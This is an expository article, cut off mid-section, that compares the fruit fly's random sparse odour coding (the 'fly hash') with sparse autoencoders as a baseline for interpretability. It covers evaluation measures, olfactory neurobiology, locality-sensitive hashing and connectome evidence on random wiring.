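# Fixed random sparse expansion, as in the fly olfactory circuit, as a baseline for interpretable features in neural networks

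## Sparse codes, learned and unlearned

A sparse code represents each input by activating a few of many units. In the fruit fly's smell circuit, about 50 input channels feed about 2,000 cells, called Kenyon cells, through largely random wiring, and only the most strongly driven few percent of the cells fire. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks get a code of the same form from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activity of a larger one. The fly's scheme produces its code without learning, while an SAE needs extensive training, which researchers undertake in the hope that each unit will come to represent one concept a person can name. Running the fly's scheme as a baseline takes little compute and shows how much of an SAE's performance comes from learning.

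### Neurons with several meanings

For each input, such as a word or an image, each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google used in many SAE experiments, this vector has 2,304 entries.

Researchers can sometimes interpret such a vector one entry (one neuron) at a time, by naming each neuron after the inputs that activate it most strongly, but this often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

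The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than its activation vector has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the space of activation vectors that corresponds to one concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect with a tiny network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

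Two facts make this possible. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with n. Nearly perpendicular features do leak into one another, so that reading off one picks up a faint trace of the rest. If only a few are present at a time there is little to leak, and a nonlinear step can filter out what there is. An activation vector x would then be a sum

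x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

in which the f's are feature directions, m is much larger than n, and nearly all the a's are zero for any given input. If that is right, the natural thing to want is the list of f's.

The superposition hypothesis may not be right, or not everywhere. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they point out that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Bricken's group show how with a small calculation. They consider a single neuron that either fires or doesn't, and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on either of two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two features,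 even though the setup involves no superposition. So a neuron that responds to a mixture doesn't prove that there is a longer list of pure features to extract.

The residual stream gives another reason not to expect much from single entries. Many SAEs work on this stream, the running total to which every layer of a language model adds its output. If we rotated the whole space and undid the rotation in the weights that read from it, every entry of the vector would change but the model would behave identically. Elhage and colleagues describe such a space as having no privileged basis.

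### One formula, two ways of choosing the weights

Both schemes compute

z = top_k(Wx)

Here x is the input vector with n entries, and W is a weight matrix with m rows, where m is larger than n. Each row of W is a direction, and multiplying W by x gives one score per row, which is high when x points along that row's direction. The top_k step, or winner-take-all, keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, the scores 0.9, −0.2, 0.4, 1.3 and 0.1 become 0.9, 0, 0, 1.3 and 0. The result z is the code. Its entries are the units, which SAE researchers call latents.

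Winner-take-all also makes individual units worth examining. It compares their scores with each other, so rotating the vector of scores would change which units win. This is true whether W is random or trained.

In the fly hash, the algorithm that computer scientists derived from the fly's olfactory circuit, W is random, mostly zeros, and fixed. No row is designed to represent a concept, so any match between a unit and a concept is due to chance. The fly's expansion factor, m divided by n, is about 40. The SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) have a similar factor of 32, which gives 73,728 units on Gemma-2-2B. Their codes are considerably sparser than the fly's. The average number of active units per input, written L0, ranges from 80 to 320 in the paper's experiments, or 0.1% to 0.4% of the total.

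An SAE finds its W by training, and for that it needs a second set of weights. The encoder computes the code and the decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from it:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The b's are constant offsets, and f is a function that leaves most units at zero. Each unit owns one column of W_dec, a direction in the original space, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the columns of the active units, each scaled by how strongly its unit fires. If superposition holds and training goes well, those columns should line up with the f's. In the original version, training minimises

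L = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the active values, multiplied by λ, which sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. Designers would rather penalise L0, but a count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. They also usually fix the length of each decoder column at one. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every value in z and lengthening the columns to compensate.

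This loss doesn't measure whether units correspond to concepts. Researchers hope that accurate and sparse reconstruction will also produce units a person can interpret, but it is easy to construct a case where it doesn't. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that an infinitely wide SAE with one active unit per input could reconstruct perfectly by giving every point in the space its own unit, and would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

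The encoder is deliberately simple. Finding the exact best sparse code for a given set of directions is computationally intractable, and there are stronger approximate methods than an SAE. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs partly because SAEs scale to billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access. Because the encoder is simple, it does nearly the same amount of computing per input as a fly hash, which makes the comparison between them fair.

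SAE designs differ mainly in f. The ReLU version sets negative scores to zero and relies on the penalty in the loss for further sparsity, but the penalty also shrinks every active value. The TopK version of Gao and colleagues drops the penalty and keeps the k largest scores for each input. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes a version that applies the limit across a whole batch, so with 1,000 inputs and k = 50 it keeps the 50,000 largest values. After training, it switches to a fixed threshold. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduces JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each unit, passes scores above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. It penalises the number of active units, using an approximate gradient where the true slope is zero. The fly also uses the TopK rule. An untrained TopK SAE is a random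 projection followed by winner-take-all, and it differs from the fly hash chiefly in having dense rather than sparse random weights.

### Four measures and their floors

Four scores do most of the work in comparing SAEs, and each has a value that a useless code would get.

Explained variance measures reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

Perfect reconstruction scores 1. Guessing the average activation vector every time scores 0, and a bad enough decoder can go below that.

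The AutoInterp score measures whether a unit has a describable meaning. A language model reads texts that activate the unit and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements". A language model then predicts which new texts activate the unit using only this description, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions. The method comes from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024), which also tests a finer variant in which the model sees texts with words marked and decides whether each marking fits the description.

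The chance score depends on the mix of test texts, which varies between evaluations. Korznikov and colleagues use 50 activating and 50 random texts per unit, so guessing scores 0.50. SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the standard evaluation suite, uses four activating texts and ten random ones, so a judge that answered "no" to everything would score 10/14, or 0.71. An AutoInterp score of 0.7 is therefore respectable on Korznikov and colleagues' test but no better than always answering "no" on SAEBench.

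A description can also score well despite being too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring scheme gave the description "the word stop" a high score for this unit. Random test texts do little to fix this, since few of them contain "stop".

Sparse probing starts with a concept that people have already labelled, such as the profession in a biography, the language of a document, or the sentiment of a review. For each concept, the tester finds the k units whose average activity differs most between texts with the concept and texts without it, then trains a linear classifier on those units alone. With k = 1, the classifier uses only the single best unit. Guessing scores 0.50, but that baseline is easy to beat. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 from raw entries of the activation vector, without an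 SAE. The search also raises the score, because the best of 73,728 candidates will correlate somewhat with almost any concept, whatever W contains.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of whether units can be used to edit a model's output. In the SAE version, the tester encodes the words "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies the values of selected units from the code for Tokyo into the code for Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the running model. If those units represent only the country, the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, the Isolation score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same, and the final score is their average.

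RAVEL averages its Cause and Isolation scores, so an edit that does nothing scores 0.5, with 0 for Cause and 1 for Isolation. Swapping the entire vector scores lower. Huang and colleagues measured about 0.40 for it on Llama2-7B, another open language model. Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 on their version of the test with a method trained directly for the purpose, so the usable range is narrow. Their procedure also trains a mask on 7,000 examples to select the units to swap, so the test involves some learning even when the code being tested is not learned.

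Explained variance and RAVEL both need a decoder. The fly hash has none, so running either test on it requires first fitting a decoder to its output. AutoInterp and sparse probing need only z.

All of these scores vary from run to run. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each SAEBench test five times on the same trained SAE, using different random seeds, and calculated the smallest difference between two single runs that can be trusted. That difference was 0.016 for AutoInterp and 0.004 for RAVEL. For single-unit sparse probing, it was 0.035 on the default five datasets and 0.004 on a newer version with 113. These figures cover only measurement noise, and retraining the SAE from another seed adds further variation.

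### What a baseline is for

A sparse-probing score of 0.70 is hard to interpret alone. It looks good compared with guessing but modest compared with the 0.65 from raw activations. A baseline should lack the property being studied and otherwise be as similar as possible, so that the difference in scores can be attributed to that property. Raw activations are the right baseline for testing whether any code helps. They are the wrong one for testing whether training helps, because an SAE also has more dimensions than they do and is sparse. A random W with the same m and k matches the SAE in dimensions and sparsity but is not trained.

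Korznikov and colleagues call this a null test. If a measure can show that an SAE has found real features, an SAE with random parts, which had no chance to find them, should score much worse on it.

When training doesn't improve the score, it may have added little, or it may have added something the measure cannot detect. Chanin gives an example of the second case, using artificial data where the true features are known. Sparse probing with 16 units gave nearly every trained SAE an accuracy above 0.99. Yet the average cosine similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy was so close to its maximum that it could not be used to distinguish a fair SAE from a better one. Korznikov and colleagues therefore present their own comparisons as a criticism of the measures and say explicitly that they are not a verdict on SAEs.

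### Three meanings of "as good as"

The claim that a random code is as good as a learned one could mean at least three things, and one can be true while another is false.

A sparse code can preserve similarity, so that nearby inputs switch on many of the same units and distant inputs switch on few of the same units. A search engine needs this property to find near neighbours. A sparse code can also provide separability, which means that a linear classifier reading many units at once can tell classes apart. Or it can provide selectivity, which means that one unit fires when one concept is present and stays silent otherwise.

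A toy code shows that separability does not require selectivity or preserved similarity. Take four kinds of input, A, B, C and D, and six units, one for each pair of kinds, where each unit fires for both members of its pair. An A input activates the units AB, AC and AD. A classifier that counts how many of those three are active gets 3 on every A and 1 on every other input, so separability is perfect. Selectivity is poor, since the unit AB fires on every B as well as every A. The code also discards similarity, because any two kinds share exactly one unit, however close or far apart they were in the input space.

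Consider a probe for A that uses only the unit AB, with a test set that is half A and half an even mix of the others. The probe is right on all the A's and on two thirds of the rest, so its accuracy is 0.83. This is far above chance, even though the unit stands for two unrelated things.

Other combinations are just as easy to build. A code with one unit per kind would be perfectly selective but would discard all similarity between kinds. The raw activation vector preserves similarity by definition, but no linear classifier on it will separate two classes if one surrounds the other like a ring around a disc. Separability also reveals little about single units in general, because multiplying z by any invertible matrix and adjusting the classifier's weights to match leaves its decisions unchanged, although every unit may now be a blend of all the old ones.

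The four measures match these distinctions only roughly. AutoInterp measures selectivity for whatever meaning the describing model can find. Sparse probing with k = 1 measures selectivity for a concept fixed in advance, with the weakness that the toy code exposes, and it gradually becomes a test of separability as k grows. In RAVEL, the mask can select a group of units, so a good score does not require any single unit to be selective. Explained variance directly measures none of the three properties, and none of the four measures tests for similarity, the property people first wanted from the fly hash.

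Researchers disagree about how much selectivity matters. One can argue that SAEs were never meant to give each concept its own unit, and that a small group of units that jointly capture a concept is good enough. Karvonen and colleagues allow for this view, since they consider one unit per concept ideal for human readers but cite research suggesting that models may spread a concept over several. Korznikov and colleagues reply that in practice people label and adjust units one at a time, and draw conclusions about the model from the results. If only groups of units carry meaning, the label on a single unit is wrong even if that unit scores well.

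## The fly olfactory circuit as a hashing algorithm

A fruit fly that has found sugar near an odour will later approach that odour, even though no two whiffs of it are identical. It also has to avoid applying what it learned to every other odour. Its brain therefore needs to give similar odours similar codes, and different odours codes that overlap little. The circuit that produces these codes has only three stages between the air and memory.

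### From the nose to the Kenyon cells

Receptor neurons on the fly's head detect odours. Most carry a single type of receptor, and each type responds to a range of odours. All the neurons with the same receptor send their fibres to the same glomerulus, a small knot of tissue in the antennal lobe. Parnas, Manoim and Lin (2024), in *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, count 51 glomeruli. Other counts differ by a few, and modellers round to 50. Projection neurons then carry the signal deeper into the brain. There are about 150 of them, according to *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body*, but those that start in the same glomerulus all carry signals from the same receptor type. At this stage, a smell is therefore represented by about 50 numbers, one firing rate per glomerulus.

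A stronger dose of an odour excites the receptor neurons more, so without a correction the fly could confuse the amount of a smell with its identity. Inhibitory neurons in the antennal lobe make this correction. *Divisive Normalization in Olfactory Population Codes* (Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson, 2010) shows that the inhibition of each channel grows in proportion to the total activity of the receptor neurons. It also reports that a model with only two variables, a channel's own input and that total, accurately predicts how the projection neurons respond. The effect resembles dividing each channel's activity by the sum across all channels. If four channels carry (5, 1, 4, 0) for a weak dose of an odour and (10, 2, 8, 0) for a strong dose, dividing by the total gives (0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0) both times.

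The projection neurons lead to the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learned associations, which has about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. *Olfactory Representations by Drosophila Mushroom Body Neurons* (Turner, Bazhenov and Laurent, 2008) estimates in two ways how many projection neurons feed each Kenyon cell. At rest, a Kenyon cell receives about 33 small excitatory pulses per second and a projection neuron fires about 4.6 times per second, and the ratio suggests seven inputs. Counting synapses from anatomical data gave 13. The paper's final estimate is about ten, with a likely range of five to 15. Most later models use six.

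A Kenyon cell fires only when its voltage rises by about 21.5 millivolts. One pulse raises the voltage by about 1.4 millivolts and fades within a few hundredths of a second, so around 15 pulses must arrive almost together. This happens only when several of the cell's channels are active at once, which makes firing rare. Turner and colleagues recorded from 71 Kenyon cells while presenting odours from a set of 25. On average, an odour made 6% of the cells fire, compared with 59% of projection neurons.

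In the last stage, Kenyon cells inhibit one another through the anterior paired lateral neuron (APL), a single large neuron on each side of the brain. Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, showed that Kenyon cells excite the APL and that the APL inhibits them in return. The competition spans the whole population. Blocking the output of just one of the three main classes of Kenyon cell hardly changed responses, and only blocking all three removed the inhibition. When the feedback loop was disrupted, more cells responded to each odour and the codes for different odours became more alike. Flies in that state could still learn to distinguish dissimilar odours, but they could not learn to tell apart two mixtures of the same ingredients in ratios of 1:4 and 4:1.

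Computer scientists summarise this stage as winner-take-all, with the top 5% of Kenyon cells as the winners. That is an idealisation, since the share of cells that fired in Turner and colleagues' recordings varied a good deal from odour to odour. Parnas and colleagues reported that 5% to 10% of cells respond reliably and about 20% respond on some presentations but not others. The APL also isn't the only source of sparseness. In a simulation by Turner and colleagues, 1,000 model cells with random inputs and realistic firing thresholds reached the observed 6% with no inhibition among them.

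### Why the fly wants few active cells

Learning takes place after the odour is encoded, at the synapses from Kenyon cells onto a small number of output neurons that steer the fly towards or away from an odour. When an odour comes with a reward, dopamine weakens the connections from the active Kenyon cells to the neurons that drive avoidance. Punishment weakens the connections to the neurons that drive approach. Parnas and colleagues point out that adjusting these synapses amounts to fitting a linear classifier on the Kenyon cells. The fly relies on separability in the sense defined earlier, with a fixed code and a learned readout.

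Sparse codes stop learning about one odour from overwriting learning about another. If two unrelated odours each activated a random 6% of 2,000 cells (120 cells), they would share about seven. If each activated 59%, more than half of the cells changed by learning about one odour would also fire for the other. Turner and colleagues tested whether real odour codes become more distinct in the Kenyon cells. They compared the responses of 40 Kenyon cells to eight odours with published responses of 24 receptor types, measuring the angle between the activity vectors for each pair of odours. The angle was larger among the Kenyon cells for 24 of the 28 pairs. The four exceptions all involved methyl salicylate, which excites only one of the 24 receptor types, so its receptor code was already about as distinct as it could be.

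Parnas and colleagues explain why overlapping codes serve a fly better than giving each odour its own cell. Without overlap, 2,000 cells could represent only 2,000 odours, and an odour would be undetectable if its cell failed to fire. The fly also couldn't apply what it learned about one odour to a similar one, because that depends on overlap between their codes. With 100 active cells out of 2,000, there are more than 10¹⁷⁰ possible codes, and they can overlap to any degree.

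### Evidence that the wiring is random

In *Random Convergence of Olfactory Inputs in the Drosophila Mushroom Body* (2013), Caron, Ruta, Abbott and Axel traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells to test whether the cells combine them in a pattern, such as grouping channels that respond to fruit or channels that neighbour one another in the antennal lobe. *Mapping Kenyon cell inputs in Drosophila using dye electroporation*, a later guide, describes the method. The experimenter makes one Kenyon cell glow, fills the projection neurons connected to it with dye, and follows the dye back to the glomeruli those neurons come from. Repeating this for many cells produces a table with a row for each Kenyon cell and a column for each glomerulus.

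Caron and colleagues found no organisation in that table. Glomeruli connected to the same Kenyon cell had no evident similarity in odour tuning, anatomy or developmental origin, and no class of Kenyon cell received particular combinations more often than the others. They concluded that each cell receives input from an apparently random set of glomeruli.

The sampling is random but not uniform. Some glomeruli appear in the table far more often than others, but there seems to be no rule about which ones are drawn together.

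Earlier recordings also suggested that the connections are random. *Testing odor response stereotypy in the Drosophila mushroom body* (2008) tested whether one could find the same Kenyon cell in different flies. Responses within a genetically marked subset of the cells were as varied as those across Kenyon cells in general. *Evolution of connectivity architecture in the Drosophila mushroom body* reports random input in two related species as well. A sample of 200 cells can still miss weak patterns, and *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes some that later wiring diagrams revealed. But computer scientists who turned the circuit into an algorithm started from the 2013 result and made the connections fully random.

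### Locality-sensitive hashing

A hash function turns a large object, such as a document, into a short tag. Ordinary hash functions scatter their inputs, so that changing one letter of a document produces an unrelated tag. This is useful for checking whether two files are identical but useless for finding files that are nearly so. A locality-sensitive hash does the opposite and tends to give similar inputs the same tag. Formally, a randomly chosen function h is locality-sensitive if, for any two inputs p and q,

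Pr[h(p) = h(q)] = sim(p, q)

where sim is a measure of similarity between 0 and 1, and the probability is over the random choice of h.

SimHash, a standard example, draws a random direction and outputs 1 if the input's dot product with it is positive or zero, and 0 otherwise. Two vectors get different bits only if the boundary between the two outputs passes between them, which happens with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. Vectors 18° apart agree on a bit 90% of the time, and vectors at right angles agree half the time. Each additional random direction adds one bit to the tag.

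Search engines use such tags to avoid comparing a query with every item. They sort the items into bins by tag in advance, then search only the query's bin and perhaps a few nearby. The results are approximate, since a true neighbour can land in a bin that isn't searched, but they are good enough for most purposes.

Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017), in *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem*, recognised the fly circuit as such a scheme. Their algorithm, with n inputs and m units as before, has three steps.

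1. Rescale or shift each input vector x so that all inputs have the same mean. This stands in for normalisation in the antennal lobe.
2. Compute y = Wx, where W is an m × n matrix of zeros and ones. Each entry is 1 with a small probability p, independently of the rest. With n = 50 and p = 6/50, each unit adds up about six inputs.
3. Apply winner-take-all to y. The result is the tag.

A binary version replaces the surviving values with ones, so the tag records only which units stayed active. This is arguably closer to the biology because, according to *A neural theory for counting memories*, Kenyon cells fire either no spikes or just a few.

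Conventional methods differ on all three of the algorithm's main features. They usually multiply by dense matrices of Gaussian random numbers, they reduce the number of dimensions, and they keep every resulting value.

### A hash by hand

A small example circuit has four input channels and six units, one for each pair of channels. Each unit adds up its two channels, and with k = 2, only the two units with the highest totals stay active. The example uses every pair instead of a random selection so that the arithmetic is easy to check.

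| Smell | 1+2 | 1+3 | 1+4 | 2+3 | 2+4 | 3+4 | Units that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (5, 1, 4, 0) | 6 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1+3 and 1+2 |
| B = (5, 2, 4, 0) | 7 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1+3 and 1+2 |
| C = (4, 1, 5, 0) | 5 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1+3 and 2+3 |
| D = (0, 5, 1, 4) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 2+4 and 2+3 |

A and B differ by one step in one channel, and they fire the same two units. C is a variant of A in which channel 3 has overtaken channel 1, and it shares one unit with A. D has a quite different profile and fires two units that A does not. The straight-line distances from A are 1 to B, 1.4 to C and 8.1 to D, so overlap with A falls as distance grows.

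The table also shows how winner-take-all tolerates small amounts of noise. A's second-place unit leads the third by 1, so a disturbance too small to close that gap doesn't change the tag. *Improving Similarity Search with High-dimensional Locality-sensitive Hashing* (Sharma and Navlakha, 2018) proves a general version of this. In the small circuit, its bound guarantees that A's tag stays the same if every channel changes by less than 0.25. The bound is conservative, since B differs from A by 1 in a channel and still gets the same tag.

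### Why random sums keep distances

Each unit adds up a random handful of input values, which gives a crude measurement of how far apart two inputs are. The errors largely cancel over many units, so together the units roughly preserve the distances between inputs.

Let u = x − x′ be the difference between two inputs. A unit that samples channels at random has scores for x and x′ that differ by the sum of the u's in its sample. Squaring that sum produces two kinds of term. A squared term uᵢ² appears whenever the unit samples channel i, which has probability p. A cross term uᵢuⱼ appears only when it samples both channels, which has probability p². Averaging over the random wiring and adding up all m units gives

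E‖Wx − Wx′‖² = mp [ (1 − p)‖x − x′‖² + p(Σuᵢ)² ]

The first term in the brackets is the squared distance between the inputs times a constant, as a distance-preserving code requires. The second is an error that depends only on the difference between the two inputs' totals, so it vanishes if all inputs have the same total. Normalisation therefore removes both concentration and the main distortion from the random sums. Changing the matrix can also remove this distortion. *Bioinspired random projections for robust, sparse classification* (Dekoninck Bruhin and Davies, 2022) uses entries of −1, 0 and 1 that average zero, and so doesn't need inputs with equal totals.

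Because the small circuit contains every pair of inputs, the squared distance between two smells' lists of scores is exactly 2‖u‖² + (Σuᵢ)², where u is the difference between their inputs. A and D have the same total, so the second term is zero and their squared distance doubles from 66 to 132. The squared distance between A and C also doubles, from 2 to 4. B's total is one higher than A's, which adds 1, so their squared distance goes from 1 to 3 rather than to 2.

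These results are averages over random wirings, and any one wiring will deviate from them. The size of the deviation depends on the number of units and on how widely the difference between two smells is spread over the channels. If two smells differ in only one of 50 channels, only the roughly 12% of cells that sample that channel receive different input. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a number of units proportional to n is always enough, and that fewer are needed when activity is spread out. With six inputs per cell and firing rates distributed as in the fly, their bound requires about 3,600 cells to guarantee, with 90% probability, that a squared length is within 50% of its expected value. The fly has about 2,000 cells, but the experiments suggest that this kind of code does much better than the bound guarantees.

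The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma states that any N points can be mapped into a space with a number of dimensions proportional to log N while nearly preserving all the distances between them. Engineers generally use it to reduce the number of dimensions, whereas the fly's circuit increases that number.

The proof by Dasgupta and colleagues covers the random sums but not the winner-take-all step that follows. They argue that keeping the largest values preserves the most informative ones, and they rely on experiments for evidence.

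### Experiments on images and words

Dasgupta and colleagues used three standard datasets: SIFT, which describes images with 128 numbers each; GloVe, which represents words as vectors of 300 numbers; and MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They took 10,000 items from each dataset and chose 1,000 of these at random as queries. A query's true neighbours were the 200 items closest to it in the original space. The algorithm's predictions were the 200 items whose tags were closest to the query's tag. Mean average precision measured how well the two ranked lists matched, with a higher score when true neighbours appeared near the top of the predicted list. Every result was averaged over 50 trials, each with new random matrices and queries.

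For a fair comparison, they first gave both methods the same amount of arithmetic. A dense Gaussian projection takes 2n operations per unit (n multiplications and n additions), while a fly unit that samples 10% of the inputs takes 0.1n additions. With the same number of operations as k conventional projections, the fly algorithm can compute 20k projections and keep the k largest.

They then examined the differences between the methods one at a time. A sparse binary matrix gave almost the same precision as the dense Gaussian one with a twentieth of the computation. The density of the matrix also mattered little. Sampling 1% of the inputs was enough on some datasets, 10% gave the most consistent results, and 50% brought no further improvement.

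How the algorithm chose its units mattered far more. In an ablation, Dasgupta and colleagues kept the expanded set of 20 × k units but replaced winner-take-all with k units picked at random in advance and used for every input. On SIFT with k = 4, this version scored 17.7%, against 32.4% for winner-take-all, although both versions computed the same 80 sums with the same kind of random weights.

The ablation shows why expansion helps. When the four units are fixed in advance, the other 76 contribute nothing, so this version is a conventional hash with four projections. Under winner-take-all, the identity of the winners is informative as well, and there are about 1.6 million ways to choose four winners from 80. The winners also tend to be the units that sample an input's strongest channels, which are its most distinctive ones. Dasgupta and colleagues observed that the algorithm works best when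 each input has a few values far above the rest, as fly odours do. Competition among random units nearly doubled the score without any learning.

A larger expansion raised the scores further. With 10n units, closer to the fly's own ratio of 40, the algorithm beat the conventional method on all three datasets at every tag length, with the widest margin for short tags. On MNIST with k = 4, it scored 44.8% against 16.0%. People tend to remember this result, but it no longer compares equal amounts of computation. For MNIST's 784 inputs, 10n is 7,840 units, which at 78 additions each require nearly 100 times the arithmetic of four Gaussian projections. The 10n results show how well the fly's design can perform when computation is plentiful, but the 20k comparisons are better evidence that it is efficient.

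The pattern also held on a fourth dataset, the 960-dimensional GIST, and for binary tags. But in these tests, Dasgupta and colleagues compared the fly's hash only with other random hashes, not with ones that learn from data. Others later built learned hashes on the fly's design.

### DenseFly

Sharma and Navlakha set out to fix a practical flaw in the 2017 algorithm. Sorting items into bins by tag speeds up a search only if many items share a bin, and the fly's tags are too distinctive for that. On a set of one million SIFT vectors, tags with 16 winners among 320 units took about 860,000 different values. Nearly every item had its own bin, so a search still had to go through the entire collection. A 16-bit SimHash put the same items into about 40,000 bins.

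Their solution was to give each item a second, shorter tag. To compute this tag, the method divides the units into blocks of 20, averages the scores in each block, and records whether each average is positive. The short tag selects a bin, and the items in that bin are then ranked by their long tags. Both tags come from the same random sums, so the second requires almost no extra computation.

Their new algorithm, DenseFly, also changes the long tag by removing the winner-take-all step. It shifts each input to a mean of zero, computes the same sparse random sums, and sets a unit to 1 if its sum is zero or above and to 0 if it is negative. The number of active units therefore varies, and a large share of the units can be active at once.

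After the shift, the tags for the four smells, with units in the order of the table, are 111100 for A, 110100 for B, 110101 for C and 100111 for D. A now differs from B in one position, from C in two and from D in four, whereas winner-take-all could not distinguish A from B. Fly tags have so few active units that only a handful of distances between them are possible, so DenseFly can measure similarity in finer steps.

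DenseFly was better at finding neighbours in nearly every test. On GloVe with 1,280 units, Sharma and Navlakha measured the area under the precision-recall curve, a summary score on which 1 is perfect. DenseFly scored 0.395, compared with 0.212 for the original fly hash with 64 winners and 0.106 for a 64-bit SimHash. On random vectors with no structure, the scores were 0.440, 0.140 and 0.066, respectively. In a search test on GloVe, DenseFly with its short tags came within 4% of the precision of a SimHash system with four separate indexes, using 40% of the query time and 38% of the memory.

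DenseFly had the same number of units as the fly hash but could use far more of them per input, so some of its advantage comes from tags that hold more information. Sharma and Navlakha describe it as approximating a SimHash of the same high dimension with less computation, and the two scored almost the same at equal dimensions. Having many units therefore seems to matter more for preserving similarity than keeping few of them active. Unlike a search engine, the fly must also store what it learns in the synapses of the cells that fire, which gives it a separate reason to keep most cells silent.

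### A code with interchangeable cells

Every test of these algorithms compared whole tags. A single unit mattered only through its contribution to the distance between two items, and a different random unit would have worked as well. The 2017 experiments used a different matrix in each trial, so unit 17 in one trial was unrelated to unit 17 in the next.

The same odour activates different Kenyon cells in different flies, but pairs of odours with similar codes in one fly tend to have similar codes in another, according to Parnas and colleagues. A fly's behaviour also doesn't seem to depend on particular cells. Dekoninck Bruhin and Davies cite recordings in which a subset of 25 Kenyon cells was enough to predict whether a fly would treat two smells as alike. Dasgupta and colleagues built their algorithm to preserve similarity and tested whether it did, without examining what any single cell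 meant.

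## Testing the random-wiring assumption against four connectomes

The case for the fly hash's random connections rested mainly on the 2013 sample of 200 Kenyon cells. Each cell came from a different fly, and only about half of its inputs were identified. Biologists have since mapped whole mushroom bodies, so researchers can now put the real wiring into the algorithm and run the same searches.

### Structure that a small sample misses

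A connectome is a map of individual neurons and the synapses between them. Researchers make one by imaging a brain with an electron microscope, then tracing every neuron and marking every synapse in the images. Four connectomes of adult fruit flies now include a complete mushroom body. The hemibrain covers part of a female's brain and has about 25,000 neurons, according to Janelia, the research campus that hosts it. FlyWire covers a second female's whole brain. BANC covers a third female's brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) describes MaleCNS, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male.

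Zheng and colleagues studied the fly brain that FlyWire later mapped. A Kenyon cell's input branches end in claws, and each claw wraps around one bouton, a swelling on the axon of a projection neuron. The team traced 7,102 claws from 1,356 Kenyon cells back to their glomeruli, then compared the result with three kinds of simulated random wiring.

The simplest simulation gave every claw a bouton at random. In 10,000 such networks, a group of mostly food-responsive glomeruli supplied about 1,422 claws on average. In the real brain they supplied 1,916 and converged on the same Kenyon cells more often than chance predicts. A stricter simulation kept the real number of claws on each bouton, and the food glomeruli still converged too often. The excess disappeared only when the simulation gave each claw one of its five nearest boutons. Most of the structure therefore seems to come from geometry,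 because the axons that carry food odours end close together and a Kenyon cell with branches in that region tends to pick up several of them.

Zheng and colleagues also explained why the 2013 study had found no structure in the wiring. When they reduced their own data to the size of the 2013 dataset, they could no longer detect the food group. *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila* (Cheng, Charng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for the hemibrain. In the full data, the three main classes of Kenyon cell favour different glomeruli, but the wiring looked random when the analysis included only 200 cells and some of their connections.

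In a simulated discrimination task, Zheng and colleagues found that a network with the real wiring made more errors than one in which every glomerulus was equally likely to supply each claw. Performance recovered when all the activity came through the favoured, mostly food-responsive glomeruli. They did not test similarity search, which is what computer scientists had borrowed the circuit for.

### Putting real wiring into the hash

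Senge (2026), an independent researcher, ran that test in *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm*. The data covered seven hemispheres, one from the hemibrain and two from each of the other three connectomes. For each hemisphere, Senge built a table of zeros and ones recording which glomeruli connect to which Kenyon cells, used it as the weight matrix W, and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

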